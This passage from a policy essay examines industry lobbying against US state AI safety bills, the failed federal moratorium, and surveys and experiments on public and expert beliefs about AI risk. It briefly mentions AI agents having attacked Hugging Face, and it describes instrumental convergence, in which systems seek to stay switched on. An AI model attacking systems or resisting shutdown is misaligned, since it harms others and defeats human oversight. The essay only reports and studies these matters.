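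His main objection is hard to accept as his real reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers. A better clue to his reasons may be his remark, days before the veto, that a decision like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was". The *Los Angeles Times* lists more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that a16z hired one of his confidants, Jason Kinney, as a lobbyist. Transformer's publisher takes money from safety donors, and the article is openly critical of Newsom, but hiring a governor's friend is a normal way to buy access.

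However, Newsom defied the industry on other bills. That month he signed more than a dozen AI laws and a limit on addictive social media feeds that trade groups for the big platforms had fought. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, notes that observers attributed the veto to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from California's members of Congress. Those members gave a Democratic governor political cover that a16z could not have given him. Among the bill's supporters, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* speculated about Pelosi's AI investments and her family's political ambitions, but a representative from San Francisco could easily side with one of the city's main industries without a hidden motive.

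### The attempt to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI and automated decisions for ten years. The Senate's version instead tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimates that the pause would have halted more than 1,000 state bills.

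OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and a16z and several trade groups wanted a single national standard. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt. The opposition extended well beyond safety advocates to 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws relied on cost and on competition with China. Their favourite statistic was the number of state bills, which exaggerates the burden. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 of them (about 12 percent) became law, and no single company has to obey all of those. CCIA also estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from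 faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If state laws barely slow adoption, some 94 percent of the saving disappears.

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave a more convincing example in a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the information they could use to do it. Hiring more lawyers cannot resolve a conflict like that, but a law on age verification could, without suspending state AI laws in general.

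Two days before the vote, Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, agreed on a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

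The industry lost because its proposal threatened laws and money that senators' constituents already had, and fear of catastrophe had little to do with the result. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that Blackburn worried about AI that targets children and produces fake images. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat, cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Other Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws and did not want to endanger popular internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

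Republican leaders tried again in November to put language preempting state AI laws into the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed. On 11 December President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws this way. No court had ruled on this by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

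Some states gave way anyway. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a lighter one based on notices, while suits by Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were pending. EPIC says the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, and a House committee passed it unanimously. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then told the state Senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and that the bill died. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, so his voters evidently did not punish him for the bill. Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto.

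In Congress, the argument has moved from whether to override state AI laws to which ones to override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed its three-year freeze. The two representatives' FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard that would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

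At the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. The Democrats' new House majority of at least 259 is well short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto by Trump, who wants the opposite kind of law from the one they want. The most likely result over the next two years may be more lawsuits and more pressure on individual states.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. The new law makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. Wiener dropped a clause that would have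 required outside audits from 2030.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. The Chamber of Progress and other trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed the European Union's code of practice or had agreed to federal testing. a16z repeated its argument that state laws on AI development may violate the Constitution by burdening commerce between states, a question courts have not settled.

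Opponents of SB 53 mostly argued that it duplicated other rules, which was a reasonable objection because the largest developers already faced similar duties in Europe. The claim that the law would damage start-ups was much weaker, given the revenue threshold. The old prediction that safety laws would drive developers out of California was also much weaker. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. However, SB 53 requires far less than SB 1047 would have, so this is little evidence about whether the earlier bill would have driven developers away.

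The veto helped SB 53 pass. When Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, he asked several academics, including Li, to study the risks of advanced models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Newsom could then sign a bill that cost the leading developers little and followed advice he had commissioned, partly from Li, a prominent critic of the vetoed bill.

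The two California bills make the clearest comparison among the four cases, because the sponsor, the governor, the industry and the subject were the same. The biggest change was to the text, from which Wiener removed the shutdown requirement, the audits, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and the larger penalties. AI had also advanced for a year and the Senate had voted against the moratorium, so the text may not explain the whole difference in outcome. Still, it suggests that Newsom was always willing to regulate catastrophic risk if the rules did not burden the industry much.

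### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores sponsored it, and Bores's support for it later made him a target in his race for Congress.

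Midha, the a16z partner who had campaigned against SB 1047, called it a stupid bill that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Anthropic took no official position, but Jack Clark worried that the fines could endanger smaller companies. Gounardes answered that he had designed the bill to exclude them. The $100 million threshold supports that, though a company above it can still be small compared with Google. Clark's mistake resembles a16z's claim about start-ups, and it shows that people who favour regulation also misdescribe bills they dislike.

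New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, about a week after Trump's executive order, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The legislature passed the agreed changes early in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold for developers | A model costing over $100 million to train | $500 million in yearly revenue | $100 million spent on training | $500 million in yearly revenue |
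| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as in New York's original bill. Hochul's changes cut New York's fines by 90 percent and removed the ban, the only part of the bill that could have stopped a company from releasing a product. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

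According to press reports at the time, Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill with California's text. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. This is decent evidence that the argument against a patchwork of state laws decided the outcome, since the amendments moved the Act towards SB 53 in nearly every row of the table. It doesn't show whether a company suggested the wording, whether Hochul feared a federal lawsuit, or whether she thought California had got it right.

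### How industry won

Doubt about the risk played the smallest part in these fights. Lofgren said that SB 1047 had "little evidentiary basis", and a16z told Wiener that the bill's benefits were "essentially nil", partly because existing laws already forbid bioweapons and cyberattacks. But Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to fix, and Hochul signed a law on AI risk. If the industry persuaded these governors of anything, it was that particular safeguards would cost too much or work badly.

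The cost argument appeared in all four fights, usually with a warning about China, and it often relied on false or inflated claims. a16z's letter has one of Kaufmann's marks of threat inflation, a series of worst-case claims about largely separate questions. The firm warned of harm to start-ups, criminal penalties, new civil liability, damage to the state's economy, vague rules, excessive shutdown duties and unfair treatment of open models, and it also called the bill unconstitutional. Inflating the threat of regulation in this way could leave a legislator with an accurate view of AI's dangers but a distorted view of the remedy.

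Yet the same argument failed to save the moratorium or stop SB 53, so it cannot be the only explanation for the victories. Access seems to explain more. The industry and its allies did best where one official or a few leaders could decide in private, as with Newsom's veto, Hochul's amendments and the death of Fiefia's bill, and worst in the Senate's recorded vote. The pattern has exceptions, since the House passed the moratorium and Connecticut's governor ignored CCIA. It is also hard to separate the effect of access from that of economic concerns. A governor who takes an investor's call mostly hears about jobs and tax revenue, and might have worried about those anyway.

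Four cases are too few to estimate how often industry wins, and they are not independent. SB 53 grew out of the veto of SB 1047, and New York copied much of SB 53. All four cases are well known because of public fights, so they leave out bills that legislators quietly dropped. The cases also cannot establish that the stricter versions would have made anyone safer, which depends on how well audits and shutdown plans work.

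The governors' offices may have better evidence on influence. Researchers could compare Hochul's drafts with wording that companies and trade groups sent her, and check Newsom's calendar for the two weeks before the veto. If whole sentences matched, it would be much harder to dismiss access as an explanation. If her own lawyers wrote the drafts, working from California's statute, the case for access in New York would be much weaker.

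## Surveys and experiments on what people believe

Opinion polls show that Americans are worried about AI, which suggests that paid reassurance has not persuaded them it is safe. In the exit poll that NBC News ran for the November 2026 elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. But such answers only reflect a general mood. Worried people may still know little about the risks or care more about other issues, and the laws they live under may not address their concerns.

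### What Americans tell pollsters

The longest run of comparable answers comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The latest survey, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) randomly swaps the order of the first two answers so that neither gains from coming first.

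| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| More concerned, ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| More concerned, ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT had come out only about two weeks before the 2022 survey, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction before the next one. Overall concern has hardly changed since, although the industry's spending on lobbying and elections has multiplied. Without a comparison group, nobody can rule out that concern would have kept rising if the industry hadn't spent that money. After 2023, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30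 but fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Excitement stayed at 7 or 8 percent in the older group, so most of the shift there was to the middle answer. Successful reassurance could explain that shift, but so could growing familiarity with AI.

Other pollsters get similar majorities with different questions. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March, in which 57 percent said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in October, 57 percent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. NBC's 57 percent in March and two-thirds in November are not evidence that worry grew by ten points, because the questions differ and people who turn out to vote differ from people who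 are only registered.

Polls with nearly identical headline figures can differ once people without an opinion are excluded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports 64 percent for a similar question that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked that autumn. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the later poll gave an opinion. Among Pew's respondents who had a view, 75 percent said too quickly, compared with about 65 percent in the later poll. Either opinion softened over the summer, which seems unlikely after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, or people who are unsure tend to pick "about right" when they aren't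 offered "not sure".

Fewer people want AI stopped than want it slowed. In a CNBC survey of registered voters in October, 52 percent favoured companies pausing advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32 percent were against, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a second-hand account that gives no sample size. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop development altogether. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet they wanted companies to slow down.

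Those two wishes conflict, so a campaigner can change the subject in the way Kaufmann described. So far, most people have favored caution over competing with China when pollsters have asked them to choose. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that, in a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. The same voters disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Opponents of any particular law can use that disagreement to argue against it without denying any of the dangers.

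Many Americans also distrust AI companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities of 2,064 adults thought AI companies promoted AI use to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted medical advances. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters funded by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 8 percent of Democrats, 9 percent of independents and 18 percent of Republicans trusted companies to put enough weight on safety, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. The group wanted such a result, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but they are consistent with the CBS survey. The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations are much more trusting than the people in these surveys.

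### What the worry is about

Most of this concern is about present harms or harms that people expect soon. In the Pew survey of June 2026, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 63 percent of 1,001 registered voters said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts job creation.

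The October poll described by ABC News is the most useful here because it asked about several dangers in the same way. The figures are the percentages of respondents who called each one a "high risk".

| Possible result of AI's growth | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73 | over half | over half |
| Many jobs disappear | 65 | over half | over half |
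| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62 | 68 | 55 |
| Economic inequality grows | 54 | 66 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 24 |

Extinction came last, but a third of the public is still a large share, about the same as the 34 percent who saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, which it already does. People worry more when asked about control instead of extinction. Most respondents in the September CBS survey feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though more feared what people would do with the models. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Both polls followed a summer of alarming news, so they may have measured concern at its peak.

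Opposition to data centres (the large buildings full of computers that run AI) is much weaker evidence of what people believe about catastrophic risk. People may object to the noise, the water use or their electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, and that 48 percent of Americans would oppose it strongly. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit. Opposition does go together with worry about AI to some extent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose a local data centre, while those who expect it to help are more open to one.

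Several other economic issues also worry more people than AI does. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how concerned people were about eight economic issues. Forty-nine percent were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, which put it sixth, behind health care (69 percent), food, housing, gasoline and electricity, and ahead of people being unable to find work (44 percent). The November exit poll does not show where AI ranks, because it asked voters to choose the country's most important problem from six options that did not include AI (Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, 2026). The economy came first with 39 percent and the state of democracy second with 33. Data centres were a major factor for over half of the voters CBS interviewed, but not the most important one.

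If industry money has had an effect, these low rankings are the best evidence of it in the polls. A company that wants no new rules can succeed even if voters feel unsafe, as long as they vote on other issues. But voters have always cared most about prices and jobs, and AI would probably rank below health care even without industry spending.

### What experts believe

Judging whether the public underrates a risk requires a better estimate for comparison. The usual choice is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 percent. Some very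 high answers raised the mean to about 16 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

A second group answered a narrower question, about extinction or loss of power that happens because humans cannot control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. An event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it, so either the wording affected the answers or the two groups differed by chance. In both cases, an answer of 5 or 10 percent is a rough impression rather than the result of a calculation that one could check.

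Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part. Among everyone contacted, the lowest of those results would be about 6 percent instead of 38 if none of the others would have put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 91 percent if all of them would have. Neither extreme is credible, and Grace and her colleagues tried to limit the problem by offering payment and saying little in the invitation about the survey's contents. Still, a researcher who finds the subject silly has less reason to finish a long questionnaire about it. The answers are also three years old.

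In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but the gap hardly narrowed. The superforecasters also gave a lower chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, 2.3 percent against the specialists' 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. This miss weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters because of their better records, but one short-term question cannot show who is right about 2100.

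Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Safety advocates can take this as a sign that ignorance causes complacency, but it could also be that experts who find these ideas implausible don't read much about them. A survey of 111 volunteers cannot show which explanation is right.

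It is unclear whether working for a company changes an expert's view. In a 2024 Pew survey of 1,013 American AI experts, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. This difference may arise because people who distrust companies tend not to join them. The question also measured trust in companies rather than how dangerous each group thinks AI is.

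The same survey fits poorly with the view that industry has made the public complacent about AI. In it, 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 16 percent of the public expected a positive effect on society. If the experts are right, the public overrates the danger, and "threat inflation" is a better description than "downplaying". However, these experts are people who publish on AI or speak at conferences about it. They know how the systems work but are not authorities on the job market, and most of them earn their living from the technology.

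This makes the fourth test, whether beliefs end up further from the evidence, hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Expert estimates range from less than 0.5 percent to well above 10 percent, and the public's answers are not percentages. A person who ticks "high risk" for extinction may have in mind 5 percent, the median researcher's view, or 60 percent, which is far above it. So these polls cannot show whether the third of Americans who chose "high risk" are overrating the danger or the other two-thirds are underrating it.

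Experts largely agree on a narrower point, that the danger deserves serious attention. In Field's survey, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About 70 percent of respondents in the AI Impacts survey wanted more priority for research on AI safety. It is therefore false that only a cult or a few cranks take the danger seriously, whatever the true probability of catastrophe, and it is also false that most experts expect one. Pollsters could ask the public what share of AI researchers hold each view and mark the answers right or wrong.

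### Experiments on doubt

Climate researchers have done this for years, and their experiments show how much raising doubt can change what people think experts believe. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, asked 2,167 Americans to estimate the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. Some then saw a chart giving the true figure, 97 percent. Others saw a website for a petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists disagree. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw both with a warning in between. Everyone then gave a second estimate.

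| What people saw | Change in their estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| The 97 percent figure | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The figure, then the petition | +0.5 |
| The figure, a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The figure, a detailed warning, then the petition | +13 |

The petition cancelled almost all of the effect of the true figure. The general warning, that politically motivated groups try to create an appearance of disagreement, preserved about a third of the effect. The detailed warning added facts about the petition, such as that its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and preserved nearly two-thirds. Psychologists call this inoculation, because a weakened form of the misleading message prepares people for the real one.

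In one experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker warned participants by having them read about cigarette advertisements that relied on fake experts. The participants then read about the same petition, which had no overall effect on them. Among people who had not been warned, the petition reduced acceptance of human-caused warming in strong supporters of free markets and increased it in opponents. In another experiment, a news article that gave equal space to a climate scientist and a contrarian lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, again mostly among free-market supporters.

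Giving both sides equal space can mislead readers even when they have the correct numbers. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue. About half of the participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those readers saw less agreement among the experts, and their ratings distinguished less clearly between issues on which nearly all the experts agreed and issues on which the panel was split. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

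The climate experiments apply to only some questions about AI. They work because there is a right answer, and the petition moves people away from it. Researchers have no consensus on extinction from AI comparable to the 97 percent agreement on climate change, so a journalist who quotes a worried researcher and an unworried one is describing the field fairly. Koehler's result matters more for questions where evidence has accumulated, such as whether a certain kind of hiring software discriminates. On those questions, a company could use one friendly expert to make a settled matter look open.

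Advance warnings need more care with AI than with climate. Telling people that companies hire fake experts would have prepared them well for the cigarette advertisements. If safety advocates said the same about everyone who doubts catastrophic risk, they would teach people to dismiss Narayanan and Kapoor, who are independent and want governments to monitor AI. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed several studies of online games meant to inoculate players against fake news and found that the games mainly made players more suspicious of all news, true or false. Such general suspicion would be harmful in the AI debate because honest experts disagree.

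Disclosing who paid is a gentler remedy, but it works unevenly. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had funded the same trial. Doctors discounted even rigorous company-funded trials, so disclosure made them more cautious but no better at judging quality. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even higher advice, perhaps because they felt the guessers had been warned, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough.

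Neither result comes from a study of AI, but one would be easy to design. Researchers could give some people an article against a safety bill, ending with a note that names either no funder or a technology company, and give others an article for the bill with a note that names a safety donor. They could then check whether readers' beliefs about what the bill requires became more accurate, since measuring only trust would repeat the limitation of the doctors' study.

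### Do stories of catastrophe distract?

Critics on the left argue that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which worried participants much more to begin with.

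This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, since the samples were large and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance. An important limit is that people answering a questionnaire can rate extinction as a serious danger without lowering their rating of discrimination, while a legislative committee with time for three hearings has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines shortly after people read them, whereas the critics are concerned with years of coverage. The ABC poll offers some limited support for the experimental result, since extinction still came last on its list after three years of public warnings.

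### Why lawmakers may move when voters do not

Campaigns find it very hard to change votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns mailed, telephoned or visited randomly selected voters. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact months before the election sometimes had an effect at first, but it faded before people voted. Television advertisements have slightly more effect. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertisements with about 34,000 people and found that an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 on a five-point scale.

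Kalla and Broockman found exceptions, and AI resembles them. Campaign contact did change votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. Most of the AI networks' money went into primaries. Party is also a weak guide on AI. When NBC asked in March which party would handle it better, 20 percent said the Republicans, 19 percent the Democrats, and most of the rest said neither or saw no difference. Opinions that aren't tied to a party are easier to change, in either direction. Views on AI may become more partisan, however. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

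Legislators are a much smaller audience, and money can help donors reach them in person. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill, telling some that the attendees were local constituents and others that they were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available to the donors. A meeting does not guarantee a vote, but it lets donors make an argument about start-ups or China to the person who decides, often with nobody there to answer it.

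Lawmakers may also misread their voters. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and compared their guesses about constituents' opinions with polling estimates. Most guessed badly, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information guessed worse. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled New Mexico voters on a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. If congressional staff misjudge opinion on AI in a similar way, a two-thirds majority in an exit poll may influence lawmakers less than what recent visitors to their offices told them.

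Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information, and legislators engaged with both kinds about equally. Safety advocates and companies can both tell stories, so this result does not by itself favour either side. It does mean that better evidence is less of an advantage with legislators than one might hope, even on a technical subject.

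A legislator who knows exactly what voters think may still have little reason to act on it. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters in a district want strict AI rules, but only two of them would change their vote over the issue. A member who expects to win 55 to 45 can ignore all 60 and still win 53 to 47. The same member might think harder about a super PAC that could spend millions on advertisements about something else. The member's incentives would change if AI became more important to how people vote, so Pew's ranking of concerns is a better measure to watch than the share of people who say they are worried.
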